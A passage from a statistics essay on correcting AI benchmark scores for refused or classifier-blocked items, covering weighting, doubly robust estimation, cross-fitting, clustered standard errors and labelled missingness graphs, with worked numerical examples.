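The other simple method counts each scored item 1/p(X) times instead of predicting any scores. An item with a 25% chance of an answer counts four times, once for itself and three times for similar items that the system refused. Horvitz and Thompson proposed this kind of weighting for surveys in 1952. Survey designers usually know the probabilities because they chose them, but an evaluator has to estimate them from the pattern of refusals.

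In Case A, the trained system got 510 general items right, each with a weight of 1, and 60 biology items right, each with a weight of 4. The weighted total is 510 + 240 = 750 right answers out of 1,000, which is the true 75%.

Weighting fails if the answer probabilities are wrong. Suppose the evaluator uses a biology probability of 50% from a run before a classifier became stricter, when the correct value is now 25%. The weighted total is then 510 + 120 = 630, or 63%. Dividing by the sum of the weights (600 + 200 = 800) instead of the number of items gives 78.75%. This adjustment often improves precision and keeps the estimate between 0% and 100%, but it doesn't correct a wrong probability.

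Weighting is also less precise, because it doesn't use the relationship between the features and correctness. In a simulation by Kang and Schafer with 1,000 cases, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 1.81 for weighting with the right probabilities and 1.17 for regression with the right outcome model.

### Using one model to correct the other

The augmented estimator starts with the predictions and uses the scored items to correct them. For each arm:

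estimated accuracy = average over all items of m(X) + (R / p(X)) × (Y − m(X))

For a refused item, R = 0, so the formula uses only the predicted score. For a scored item, it also adds the actual score minus the predicted score, scaled up by the item's weight. If the outcome model's predictions are too low, these differences are positive on average, so adding them corrects the estimate upward, and the weights extend this correction to the whole benchmark.

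For example, in the trained arm of Case A, the system answered 100 of the 400 biology items and got 60 right, so the correct values are m = 0.6 and p = 0.25. The table shows what happens if one or both values are wrong.

| m | p | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (wrong) | 0.25 (right) | 50% | +10 points | 60% |
| 0.6 (right) | 0.5 (wrong) | 60% | 0 | 60% |
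| 0.5 (wrong) | 0.5 (wrong) | 50% | +5 points | 55% |

In the first row, the model predicts 50 right answers among the 100 scored items, but there are 60. Each scored item has a weight of four, so the excess of 10 adds 40 right answers across the 400 items, which raises the estimate by 10 percentage points. In the second row, the predictions are right on average, so the correction is zero even though the weights are wrong. In the third row, the weight is only two, so the correction for the same excess of 10 is half as large as it should be.

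The bias follows from the formula. Let m₀ and p₀ be the true accuracy and the true answer probability for items with features X.

1. A share p₀ of these items get an answer. Because refusal is unrelated to correctness among them, the share of answers that are right is m₀.
2. The average correction is therefore (p₀ / p) × (m₀ − m).
3. Adding the prediction m and subtracting the truth m₀ gives the bias for these items.

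After rearranging and averaging over all items:

bias = average of (m − m₀) × (1 − p₀ / p)

The first factor is zero if the outcome model is right, and the second is zero if the answer-probability model is right, so the product is zero if either model is right. For the third row of the table, the formula gives (0.5 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.25 / 0.5) = −0.05, which is the missing 5 points.

Since the bias is a product, two models that are each slightly wrong can still give a good estimate. If the outcome model is off by 5 points everywhere and the answer probabilities are a tenth too high, the bias is less than half a point.

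The second factor also determines when the correction makes the estimate worse. For a single group of items, an answer probability that is too high leaves part of the original error, as in the third row. A probability that is too low makes the correction overshoot, and one below half the true value gives a worse estimate than no correction. With m = 0.5 and p = 0.05, the excess of 10 right answers counts 20 times and the estimate for biology is 100%. With p = 0.02, the estimate is 175%.

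In Case A, the evaluator can read the accuracy and the answer probability for each topic from the results file. Imputation, weighting and the augmented estimator then all give 75% for the trained system and 68% for the untrained one. The augmented estimator has an advantage only when there are too many features for this simple calculation and the evaluator can't be sure that either model is right.

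### When refusal depends on correctness

In Case B, where the trained system got 80 of its 100 scored biology items right, both models still fit the observed data for each topic perfectly, with m = 0.8 and p = 0.25 for biology. The correction is zero and the estimate for biology is 80% instead of 60%, so the estimated effect is +15 points, the same as the topic formula gave.

Knowing the true accuracy wouldn't help either. If the evaluator knew that the true accuracy for biology was 60% and set m = 0.6, the model would predict 60 right answers among the 100 scored items, but the actual number is 80. The correction would count the 20 extra right answers four times, raising the estimate from 60% back to 80%.

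The bias formula doesn't show this problem, because its first step relies on the assumption that answered items are as likely to be right as refused items with the same features would have been. A doubly robust estimate is robust to an error in one of its two models only if that assumption holds. If it fails, an evaluator needs either more information about the refused items or a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how the estimate changes as the assumption is relaxed.

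Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, separate these two problems in a related setting, where users choose which language model to use and then rate it. They first prove that a small randomized experiment, together with a simulator that can rerun each model on stored prompts, is enough to determine how well each model would do. They then compare six types of estimator that use the much larger usage log in different ways to reduce error, and find that none is best in every setting. The log could make an estimate more precise, but its size did not make the comparison between models valid.

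### The dispute over "two chances"

Survey statisticians combined predictions with weights long before anyone used the term "doubly robust". Cassel, Särndal and Wretman proposed the augmented estimator for survey averages in 1976, according to Kang and Schafer. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao independently developed a more general version in *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors Are Not Always Observed* (1994). They started with a weighted estimate and added a term to make it more precise. Later work in the 1990s showed that the best choice of this term also protects the estimate against a wrong answer-probability model.

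In *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models* (2005), Bang and Robins recommended doubly robust estimators for routine use. They argued that an analyst gets "two chances to get nearly correct inferences", because the bias will be small if either model is nearly right.

Kang and Schafer tested what happens when both models are somewhat wrong. They simulated a population with an average outcome of 210, but half the outcomes were missing and the recorded ones averaged 200. The analyst saw distorted versions of the true features. Models that used these features seemed reasonable, and their predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the true models. The table gives the typical error over 1,000 simulated samples of 1,000 cases.

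| Method | Both models right | Both models wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model only | 1.17 | 1.72 |
| Weighting only | 1.81 | 12.10 |
| Augmented estimator | 1.17 | 157.21 |
| Outcome model fitted with weights | 1.17 | 3.33 |

The last method, which is also doubly robust, fits the outcome model with more weight on cases that have a low answer probability, then averages the predictions. It did far better than the standard augmented estimator, but neither beat plain regression when both models were wrong. A few extreme estimates account for most of the augmented estimator's 157.21, though its median error was also worse than plain regression's (5.32 against 1.15). Kang and Schafer concluded that, in at least some settings, using two wrong models is no better than using one.

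Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, blamed the extreme weights. In one simulated sample, the wrong model gave a case a weight of 17,068 instead of the correct 38.7. If the outcome had been a yes-or-no variable, coded 1 or 0, weighting alone could have estimated its average at more than 17, although that average cannot exceed 1. They also suggested that the example favored regression, either by luck or by "cherry-picking". To test this, they kept the same simulated population but hid the outcomes that had been recorded and revealed the ones that had been missing. With both models wrong, regression now had a typical error of about 5.2, compared with 3.0 to 3.4 for the doubly robust estimators.

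In their *Rejoinder*, Kang and Schafer denied picking the example to favor regression and said they had expected the doubly robust methods to perform better. Regression had done well because its overestimates and underestimates for the missing cases roughly cancelled out. They also complained that Bang and Robins had recommended these estimators without warning about extreme weights. But the two sides disagreed less about the statistics than their tone suggests. Kang and Schafer accepted that either approach can work well with appropriate safeguards, and Robins and colleagues pointed out that one of them had warned in 2000 that imputation may be preferable when the weights vary widely.

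### Very small answer probabilities

The dispute matters for refused items because the probability that a model answers them can be tiny. With equal weights, each of Fable 5's six scored responses on RareBench would represent 187 cases, and changing one response from wrong to right would raise the estimated accuracy by about 17 points.

Statisticians have suggested several precautions:

- Inspect the weights before looking at the estimate. Kang and Schafer treat very large weights as a possible sign that the answer-probability model is wrong. They advise against deleting the cases that have them, because these are the recorded cases that most resemble the missing ones.
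- Use predictions alone where the answer probability is very low. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, suggest a hybrid that switches from the augmented formula to the outcome model below some small threshold. Kang and Schafer liked the idea and proposed a gradual transition instead of a sharp cutoff.
- Choose a form that can't produce an impossible accuracy. If the evaluator fits a logistic regression with weights of 1/p(X) and averages its predictions, the estimate is doubly robust and always lies between 0% and 100%.
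- Try several versions of both models. Robins and colleagues recommend a grid of estimates, with a row for each answer-probability model and a column for each outcome model. If one of the answer-probability models is right, all the estimates in its row should agree apart from sampling error.

On a benchmark, the hybrid is not doubly robust for the items that the system refuses most often, because below the threshold the estimate depends entirely on the outcome model.

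The grid can't reveal the problem in Case B. All the models there could give 80%, because they would all be fitted to the same unrepresentative answers.

### Cross-fitting

Since 2007, analysts have increasingly used machine learning to fit the two models, so they no longer have to choose the right equation in advance. But a flexible model can memorize its training data. If the outcome model memorizes the 100 scored biology items in Case A, it predicts 1 for the 60 right answers and 0 for the 40 wrong ones. Y − m(X) is then zero for every scored item, so the correction is zero too, even if the predictions for the 300 refused items are badly wrong.

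Cross-fitting prevents this by never using an item to train the model that makes its prediction:

1. Divide the items at random into, say, five groups.
2. Fit both models on four of the groups.
3. Use them to calculate m(X) + (R / p(X)) × (Y − m(X)) for each item in the fifth group.
4. Repeat until every group has been the fifth one, and average the results over all items.

On a benchmark, all the runs of an item should go into the same group, and so should closely related items. Otherwise a model could learn the answer to an item from one run and appear to predict it in another.

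Bia, Huber and Lafférs (2020), in *Double machine learning for sample selection models* (published in the *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics* in 2024), combined cross-fitting with the augmented estimator for treatment effects when some outcomes are missing. They tested whether Job Corps, a US training program for disadvantaged young people, raised women's hourly wages one and four years later. The data include wages only for women who had jobs, and training may affect who has a job, just as a training method may affect which items a model answers. They found some evidence that training increased wages in the longer run.

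Their formula also divides by the probability that a person gets the treatment, because each person either had the training or didn't. An evaluator who runs every item in both arms doesn't need this step. If the budget is too small for that, the evaluator could assign each item to one arm at random and divide by one half as well as by the answer probability.

Bia and colleagues also cover features that the treatment affects, as happens when a classifier reacts to an agent's progress. They give another estimator for cases where unrecorded causes affect both the outcome and whether it is missing. This estimator requires an instrument, which is a variable that affects whether the outcome is recorded but has no effect on the outcome itself. *Double machine learning for causal inference in a multivariate sample selection model* (2025) and *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis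 for sample selection models* (2026) extend this work.

Because the bias is the product of the two models' errors, each error can shrink fairly slowly as the number of cases grows. Roughly, a model's typical error must shrink at least as fast as one over the fourth root of the number of cases. With 10,000 cases that is 0.1, and the product of two such errors is 0.01, about the size of ordinary sampling error. With 200 items, each error could be around 0.27 and the product 0.07, so the theory is little reassurance for a small benchmark. Bia and colleagues found that their estimators did decently in simulations with several thousand observations, which is more than many benchmarks have. A logistic regression on a few carefully chosen features may work better for a few hundred items.

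### Standard errors for paired and repeated items

The augmented formula gives one number for each item, and the estimate is the average of these numbers. If the items are independent, the standard error is the standard deviation of these numbers divided by the square root of the number of items. For the trained system's biology items in Case A, with the right models, the formula gives 2.2 for a right answer, −1.8 for a wrong answer and 0.6 for a refusal. The standard deviation is 0.98, so the standard error over 400 items is 4.9 points. The standard error would have been 2.4 points if the system had answered all 400 items.

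To find the standard error of the effect, the evaluator should subtract each item's number at A = 0 from its number at A = 1 and calculate the standard deviation of the differences. An item that is hard for one system is usually hard for the other, and subtracting removes some of this shared variation. Take Case A and suppose, as before, that the untrained system answered every item that the trained one answered. Suppose also that training never turned a right answer into a wrong one. The standard errors of the 7-point effect are then:

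| Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Every item answered, items paired | 0.8 points |
| With refusals, items paired | 1.9 points |
| With refusals, arms treated as separate samples | 2.7 points |

The estimate is unbiased, but refusals more than double its uncertainty. With pairing, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.4 to 10.6 points. These figures treat the 1,000 items as a sample from a larger population of similar questions. For the average effect on this fixed set of items, the standard error falls only to about 1.7 points, all of it due to refusals.

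Medical researchers can't pair outcomes in this way because, as Kang and Schafer note, they can't tell from the data how a patient's outcomes under two treatments are related. On a benchmark, evaluators can see how two systems' results are related from the items that both answered.

When an evaluator runs each item several times, they should first average the numbers for each item, and then calculate the standard deviation across items. Treating the runs as independent can make the standard error too small. For example, if an evaluator runs 1,000 items ten times each and every item gives the same result each time, treating the 10,000 runs as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of about 3.2.

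### Missing human ratings in clustered data

Items can also depend on each other in groups, called clusters, for example when ten questions concern the same patient or several tasks use the same dataset. Zeng and colleagues studied the doubly robust estimator for clustered data in which people rate only some of a system's messages. To get a valid standard error, they add up the numbers within each cluster and measure how much these totals vary between clusters.

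Zeng and colleagues tested the method on OpenAssistant Conversations, a public set of conversations in which people rated the messages. The cleaned data contain 81,937 messages in 9,808 conversation trees, each of which starts from one prompt and branches into different replies. The researchers treated each tree as a cluster. They hid some ratings using a known formula based on the content of the message, then tried to recover the true average ratings for quality, creativity, humor and toxicity. Their models used numerical summaries of each message's text, its role in the conversation and its language.

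The averages of the remaining ratings were biased, and their confidence intervals missed the true values. The doubly robust estimates were closer. For humor, the doubly robust interval still missed the true average when calculated as if messages were independent, but included it when calculated to allow for clusters. In a second test, whether a rating was missing depended on the conversation up to that point. Adjusting for this history brought the estimates closer to the truth for quality, humor and toxicity, and allowing for clusters made the intervals at least 10% wider.

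Zeng and colleagues hid the ratings themselves, so they knew that the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption was true. Their test is good evidence that the estimator works under that assumption, but it doesn't show how often the assumption holds for real raters.

They also ran a simulation with 10,000 observations in clusters of 100, where the true average was 5. The table shows the mean squared error.

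| Models | Outcome model only | Weighting only | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Only the outcome model right | 0.056 | 2.70 | 0.056 |
| Only the answer probability right | 2.04 | 0.056 | 0.057 |
| Both wrong | 2.06 | 2.69 | 2.58 |

The doubly robust estimator is almost as accurate when only one of its two models is right as when both are. It does worse than the outcome model alone when both are wrong, as in Kang and Schafer's simulation. The gap was wider in a smaller simulation with 1,000 observations, at 5.40 for the doubly robust estimator against 1.96 for the outcome model.

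The theory requires many clusters, none of them large compared with the full set of tasks. A benchmark with 1,000 tasks from ten datasets would be a poor fit, because the evaluator would have to estimate the variation between clusters from just ten totals.

### Raters who differ from the users

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) addresses both rater dropout and the possibility that the people and conversations in a study differ from those in actual use. Crowdworkers, for example, tend to be younger and more educated than the general population.

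Their estimator predicts ratings for the target population and then corrects the predictions with weighted errors from the people who did give ratings. The weights are larger for raters and conversations that are rare in the study but common in the target population, and for those whose ratings are more likely to be missing. One feature of the outcome model is a "persona rating", which comes from a language model instructed to rate as a person with certain characteristics would.

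Guerdan and colleagues compared methods on three datasets for which the true average was known. One was fully synthetic. Another used 1,000 real conversations from the PRISM dataset, with GPT-5's helpfulness ratings standing in for human ones. The third used 300 conversations from the DICES dataset, each with 25 human ratings of harmfulness. The researchers varied the difference between the populations, the dropout rate and the quality of the persona ratings, with 40 trials per setting. The table shows how often the 95% confidence intervals contained the true average.

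| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of available ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Outcome model only | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| Weighting only | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Doubly robust, weights from separate models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The last two rows differ only in how the researchers obtained the weights. The usual approach separately estimates the difference between the populations and the probability of a rating, then divides one by the other. When the features are summaries of text, small errors in either estimate can make the result very unstable. Learning the weights in a single step avoided much of this instability.

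The better coverage on DICES came mainly from smaller errors rather than wider intervals. On its four-point scale, the average error fell from 0.10 with the simple average to 0.02 with the best method, while the average interval width rose from 0.07 to 0.09. Even so, 86% coverage is below the nominal 95%, so an evaluator shouldn't assume the intervals are as reliable as stated when the features are complex text.

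### From missing ratings to refused items

In both of these studies, the system had answered and only the human rating was missing, whereas a refused item has no answer to rate. The augmented formula, cross-fitting and clustered standard errors still apply to refused items without change, because they depend only on which scores are missing and what the evaluator knows about each item.

Like persona ratings, other models' results on the items that the tested system refused can go into X, as a measure of difficulty. These results don't need to match what the tested system would have done. Guerdan and colleagues treat persona ratings as one more feature, so poor ratings make the outcome model less accurate but don't invalidate the method. In their DICES tests, GPT-5's persona ratings had a correlation of only 0.43 with the human ratings, but still gave better coverage than GPT-4o mini's, which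 had a correlation of 0.23.

The missing-at-random (MAR) assumption is harder to defend for refusals than for skipped human ratings. An evaluator can use a message's text to predict a skipped rating, but after a refusal has only the question and perhaps some partial work, which may not reveal whether the answer would have been right. A rater may also skip a message for a reason unrelated to its quality, such as boredom, but a model doesn't abstain for such reasons.

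Zeng and colleagues' method for conversations, which summarizes everything up to the current message, could be adapted to agent tasks with a score at each step by using a summary of the transcript as a feature. This would work if a block only hid the score for a step. If the block also changed what the agent did next, the later scores would come from different actions than the agent would have taken without the block, and the estimator would need to account for that change.

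## What if a refusal changes the outcome instead of hiding it?

Every method so far assumes that a refusal hides the system's answer without changing it. This is easy to defend when the refusal comes at the end of a task, because nothing comes afterward. But if a refusal removes the result of an early stage in a task with several stages, the later stages must run without it, and the system may finish with a different answer from the one it would have given without the interruption.

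### When the system refuses its final answer

A refusal of the final answer changes the recorded score S but leaves Y as it was. The earlier formula for a score with a fallback covers every scoring rule that keeps all the items:

S = R × Y + (1 − R) × F

F is 0 if refusals count as wrong, or the fallback's result if there is a fallback. Either way, every item has an S, so the as-deployed effect needs no correction for missing scores. If F equaled Y on every refused item, S would equal Y, and the as-deployed effect would equal the full-answer effect. Imputation is meant to achieve this by using the outcome model's prediction as F.

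In a causal diagram, S has arrows from Y, R and F. There is no arrow from R to Y, so ordinary m-graphs still apply and the earlier results on recovering the full-answer effect still hold.

Subtracting Y from both sides of the equation gives the error in each item's score:

S − Y = (1 − R) × (F − Y)

In each arm, the average error is the share of items refused times the average gap between the substitute and the answer it replaces. This is why the fallback shrank the 7-point gain in Case A to 4. On the 30% of items that the trained system refused, the fallback got 50% right, while the trained system would have got 60%, so the trained system's score was off by 0.3 × (50 − 60) = −3 points. The untrained system's score was correct because the fallback did as well as that system would have.

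Each refusal therefore lowers performance more as training improves the system on the refused topic. Anthropic sends Fable 5's blocked biology requests to a less capable model, so F should, by design, be lower than Y on hard biology items.

S can also change while Y stays the same. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.1 scores 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench because of its cybersecurity safeguards. If the safeguards are the treatment, their full-answer effect is zero and their as-deployed effect is −5.1 points. If the safeguards had passed 10% of the tasks to a fallback model, for example, the fallback's pass rate on those tasks would have to be 51 points below that of Mythos 5.1 to produce this gap. According to paddo, every successful break in Anthropic's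 attack tests also ran on the fallback model, so those failures belong to F.

The equation is harder to use when the fallback takes over partway through a task, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports for Agents' Last Exam. F then depends on the work the tested model has already done, so it can differ between the two arms even with the same fallback. Running the fallback alone on those tasks would give a different F.

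### When an earlier result is missing

de Aguas, Henckel and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Inference amid Missingness-Specific Independencies and Mechanism Shifts*, study missing values that change what happens next. In their main example, schoolchildren take a test twice, and some of them start taking stimulant medication in between. The question is whether the medication raises the second score. Some children miss the first test, which can matter in two ways. Their parents and doctors have to decide about medication without the score, and the children themselves have had less practice at taking tests.

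In an m-graph, R marks whether a score is missing. Mohan and Pearl normally draw no arrow from R to the treatment or the outcome, so the graph can't represent either effect. Here R needs an arrow to both.

Let Z be the first score, and let Rz be 1 if the child has a recorded first score and 0 if not. W again stands for recorded background features. The decision about medication then follows one of two rules:

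A = Rz × f(W, Z, chance) + (1 − Rz) × g(W, chance)

Parents and doctors use rule f when they know the score and rule g when they don't. The equation has the same form as the one for S, but the switch now comes before the outcome and can affect it.

de Aguas and colleagues represent such switches in a labelled missingness graph, or lm-graph. An analyst builds one in three steps:

1. Draw the ordinary m-graph.
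2. For each incomplete variable, decide which later variables behave differently when it is missing, and draw an arrow from its R to each of them.
3. On the arrow from the incomplete variable to each of those later variables, write the label "Rz = 0", meaning that the arrow stops working when the value is missing. Leave the label off if the two variables share a hidden cause, because they would then be related even without the arrow.

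To avoid loops, the method doesn't allow the absence of Z to change anything that helps determine whether Z is missing. If the absence of a value never changes anything later, the lm-graph is just an m-graph.

For the schoolchildren, the graph has these arrows:

- W → Z, W → Rz, W → A and W → Y
- Z → A and Z → Y, both with the label Rz = 0
- Rz → A and Rz → Y
- A → Y

To find which variables are independent among children without a first score, an analyst erases the labelled arrows and then checks the paths as usual. With Z → A erased, medication is unrelated to the first score these children would have got, among those with the same W. Statisticians call this a context-specific independence because it holds only when Rz = 0.

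Mayer, Sverdrup and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly robust treatment effect estimation with missing attributes*, examined the records of 8,248 patients with traumatic brain injury. About 8% had received tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding. Of the patients who got the drug, 46% died, compared with 18% of the others, largely because doctors gave it to patients in worse condition. Many measurements are missing from the records, but doctors in a hurry often lacked the same measurements when they chose the treatment, so those values could not have influenced their choice. An analyst who knows this can compare patients on what the doctors knew, without guessing the missing values.

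### Two effects of one treatment

Once a missing value can change the outcome, "the effect of the treatment" has two meanings. de Aguas and colleagues define both:

- The full average treatment effect (FATE) is the effect if nothing had been missing: E[Y | do(A = 1, all R = 1)] − E[Y | do(A = 0, all R = 1)].
- The natural average treatment effect (NATE) is the effect with values going missing as they normally do: E[Y | do(A = 1)] − E[Y | do(A = 0)].

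A school authority needs the FATE if it plans to make the first test compulsory, and the NATE if it expects children to keep missing it.

The FATE and the NATE can differ only if missingness affects Y by a path that doesn't go through the treatment. Suppose a missed test changed only who got medication. Both definitions set the medication by intervention, so the two effects would be equal, although the analyst would still have to account for the different prescribing rule when estimating them. The loss of test practice, represented by the arrow Rz → Y, can make them differ.

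FATE and NATE resemble the full-answer and as-deployed effects. However, FATE and NATE are both averages of the real final outcome Y, whereas the as-deployed effect is an average of S.

### A benchmark with two passes

The same structure can arise on a benchmark. In this invented example, a system attempts 1,000 items twice. On the first attempt, it writes a draft answer and some notes, and a program grades the draft. Another program, the router, then assigns each second attempt to run with a scaffold (A = 1) or without one (A = 0). The scaffold includes an instruction to build on the notes.

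A classifier blocks the first pass on 400 items, so that pass produces no score or notes for them. The second pass uses a different prompt that never triggers the classifier, so every item gets a final answer. Z is 1 if the draft was right and 0 if it was wrong.

| First pass | Items | Given the scaffold | Right without it | Right with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 400 | 25% | 90% | 94% | +4 |
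| Wrong | 200 | 80% | 30% | 55% | +25 |
| Refused | 400 | 50% | 55% | 50% | −5 |

On the 600 items with a first-pass score, the scaffold adds (400 × 4 + 200 × 25) / 600 = 11 points. On the other 400, it lowers the score by 5 points because the system uses part of its budget looking for notes that don't exist.

A simple comparison gets even the direction of the scaffold's effect wrong. The system answered 61.3% of items correctly with the scaffold (282 of 460) and 72.6% without it (392 of 540), so the scaffold seems to lower accuracy by 11.3 points. This happens because the scaffold, like tranexamic acid, was used mostly on the difficult cases.

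### Recovering the two effects

The formulas use two outcome models. Q1(W, Z, a) is the average accuracy among items with a first-pass score, given their features (W), that score (Z) and whether they got the scaffold (a). Q0(W, a) is the average accuracy among items without a first-pass score, so it leaves out Z.

The NATE is an average over the two groups as they stand:

NATE = P(Rz = 0) × average of [Q0(W, 1) − Q0(W, 0)] over items with Rz = 0, plus P(Rz = 1) × average of [Q1(W, Z, 1) − Q1(W, Z, 0)] over items with Rz = 1

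In the example this is 0.4 × (−5) + 0.6 × 11 = +4.6 points. For the items without a first-pass score, adjusting for W is enough, because the router could not have used a score that didn't exist. The calculation therefore doesn't require guessing how the refused drafts would have scored.

The FATE applies Q1 to the whole benchmark:

FATE = average over the W of all items of {average of [Q1(W, Z, 1) − Q1(W, Z, 0)] over the values of Z found among items with that W and Rz = 1}

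The derivation relies on three facts about the graph:

1. W and Z come before both the scaffold and the refusal, so setting A and Rz doesn't change them.
2. Among items with the same W, the first-pass result is unrelated to whether it is missing. The recorded drafts can therefore stand in for the refused ones.
3. Given W and Z, no hidden cause connects the final answer with the scaffold or with the first-pass refusal. Q1 therefore gives the accuracy that an item would have if its first pass went through.

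If the 400 refused drafts would have been right two thirds of the time, as the recorded ones were, the FATE is (2/3) × 4 + (1/3) × 25 = +11 points. A developer who stopped the classifier from blocking the first pass could then expect the scaffold to add 11 points instead of 4.6.

Whether the FATE matches the +11 on recorded items also depends on W. Suppose the 600 recorded items consist of 500 general items, where the scaffold adds 10 points, and 100 biology items, where it adds 16. The average gain on recorded items is still 11 points. If the 400 refused items are 100 general and 300 biology, then 40% of the whole benchmark is biology, and the FATE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 16 = 12.4 points.

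*A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for choosing features when first results are missing. If any set of features makes the data missing at random (MAR), then so does the set of fully recorded features that affect the incomplete variables or their missingness, except in certain cases with labelled arrows. Features that are only correlated with the incomplete variables or their missingness can do harm by acting as colliders. Mathur and colleagues thought income was probably such a collider in a Stockholm health survey that followed changes in sexual identity. Adding income to the imputation model consistently pulled the estimates toward no effect.

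The router must also give each kind of item some chance of getting the scaffold and some chance of not getting it. If it always used the scaffold after a wrong draft and never after a right one, neither group would contain both scaffolded and unscaffolded items to compare.

The first pass must also end before the scaffold starts running. *To adjust or not to adjust?* (2021), which deals with missing background data in randomized experiments, points out that treatment can't affect missingness that happened earlier. Such missingness is in effect another fully observed feature, so an evaluator can safely split the items by Rz. If the scaffold were already running during the first pass, it might cause some of the refusals, and the NATE formula would then compare different sets of items in the two arms.

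### When only one of the effects is recoverable

The second fact behind the FATE formula fails if the system tends to refuse the first pass on items whose draft would have been wrong. This adds the arrow Z → Rz to the graph. If all 400 refused drafts would have been wrong, the scaffold would have added 25 points on those items, and the FATE would be 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 25 = 16.6 points. If all 400 would have been right, the FATE would be 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 4 = 8.2 points. The records are the same in both cases, so the FATE isn't recoverable. The NATE is +4.6 in both cases because its formula doesn't use the missing drafts.

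The reverse can happen if the router never gives the scaffold to an item without a first-pass score. Nobody could then learn that the scaffold lowers scores on such items by 5 points, so the NATE could not be estimated. The FATE formula uses only the items with a first-pass score, so it would still give +11 if its three conditions held.

de Aguas and colleagues make a different comparison. They take two graphs and ask what happens to recoverability when the analyst adds the arrows and labels for missingness. In one graph, a hidden cause connects the outcome with the missingness of a background variable. The ordinary m-graph lets an analyst recover the treatment effect without using that variable at all. Once its missingness can change later events, the FATE isn't recoverable, because the analyst can't separate the influence of missingness on the outcome from that of the hidden cause. On a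 benchmark, unrecorded difficulty could play this part if hard items are more likely both to lose their first pass and to get a wrong final answer.

In the other graph, the labels help. The ordinary m-graph gives no way to remove the confounding between treatment and outcome. But there is no confounding among cases where a certain background variable is missing, and those cases are otherwise representative, so an analyst can recover the NATE from them alone:

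P(Y | do(A)) = P(Y | A, variable missing)

Something similar could happen on a benchmark if a router assigned items using a confidence score with hidden links to the final answer, but assigned them at random when the score was missing. If the scores were missing for reasons unrelated to the items, those items would amount to a small randomized experiment.

It is easier to check whether the FATE is recoverable than whether the NATE is. For the FATE, setting every R to 1 makes the labels irrelevant, so an analyst can use methods designed for unlabelled graphs. For the NATE, de Aguas and colleagues give a sufficient condition. For each pattern of missing values, the analyst erases the arrows that are inactive under it and looks for a set of recorded variables that removes the confounding. The overall effect is the average across patterns, weighted by how often each occurs. If the search fails,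 the NATE may still be recoverable in another way. A fast test that gives an answer for every graph is unlikely, because identifying effects in graphs with such labels is NP-hard even without missing data, which means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

An evaluator who controls the assignment can more simply have the router give each item the scaffold with the same probability, regardless of the first pass. The plain difference in final accuracy is then an unbiased estimate of the NATE. Estimating the FATE would still require assumptions about the refused drafts.

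### A doubly robust estimate of the NATE

The estimator that de Aguas and colleagues propose has the same structure as the augmented estimator for missing scores, with the probability of treatment in place of the answer probability. For each item it takes the predicted effect of the scaffold and adds a correction:

estimated NATE = average over all items of Q(1) − Q(0) + c × (Y − Q(A))

Q(1) and Q(0) are an item's predicted accuracies with and without the scaffold. The item's chance of getting the scaffold is π, and c is 1/π if it got the scaffold and −1/(1 − π) if it didn't.

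Suppose the outcome model predicts 50% accuracy with the scaffold and 30% without it for the 200 items with a wrong first draft. The predicted effect is 20 points, but the true effect is 25. Accuracy on the 160 items that got the scaffold is 5 points higher than predicted, and each item has a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. The correction is therefore 160 × 1.25 × 5 / 200 = 5 points, which brings the estimate to 25 points.

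Both models need a switch, because a missing first score changes how the router assigns items as well as how they turn out:

- accuracy: Q = Q0(W, A) + Rz × q(W, Z, A)
- log-odds of getting the scaffold: base(W) + Rz × ρ(W, Z)

The functions q and ρ describe what changes when a first score is available. An evaluator could instead fit separate models to the items with and without a first score, but the smaller group may have too few items. If the two groups share parts of one model, data from each can improve the estimates for the other.

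As before, only one of the two models has to be right, provided the assumptions in the graph hold. Benchmarks have an advantage over medicine because an evaluator who wrote the router knows π exactly, so one of the two models is already right.

Mayer and colleagues had already used the general form for patients with missing measurements, treating "missing" as one of the values a measurement can take. In their data on brain injuries, estimates from weighting and other methods that weren't doubly robust showed that tranexamic acid significantly increased deaths, while the confidence intervals of all the doubly robust estimates included zero. The doubly robust estimates agree better with randomized trials, which haven't found such harm. De Aguas and colleagues add the graph that justifies the switch and the distinction between the two effects.

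### Tests on simulated and real pupils

de Aguas and colleagues simulated the schoolchildren's graph with 5,000 cases at a time and 200 repetitions. First scores were missing for about 50% of cases in one scenario and 30% in the other. The treatment worked differently depending on whether the first score was available. They compared four methods:

- the doubly robust estimator of the NATE
- a doubly robust estimator of the FATE, which learns the effect from cases with a first score and extends it to the rest using their features
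- multiple imputation, which fills in each missing score several times with plausible values
- the missing-indicator method, a regression that includes Rz and lets the effects of other variables depend on it

The FATE and the NATE can have opposite signs, and the size of the difference depends on how many first scores are missing. The doubly robust NATE estimator did well in both simulated scenarios. Multiple imputation gave biased estimates of the NATE because its model didn't fully capture the change in behavior when a score was missing. The missing-indicator method was less biased and is a reasonable first choice for an evaluator who wants something simple. Epidemiologists have used it since the 1990s without a justification from causal graphs. The simulated data came from the kind of system that the lm-graph describes, so these results don't show how common such systems are.

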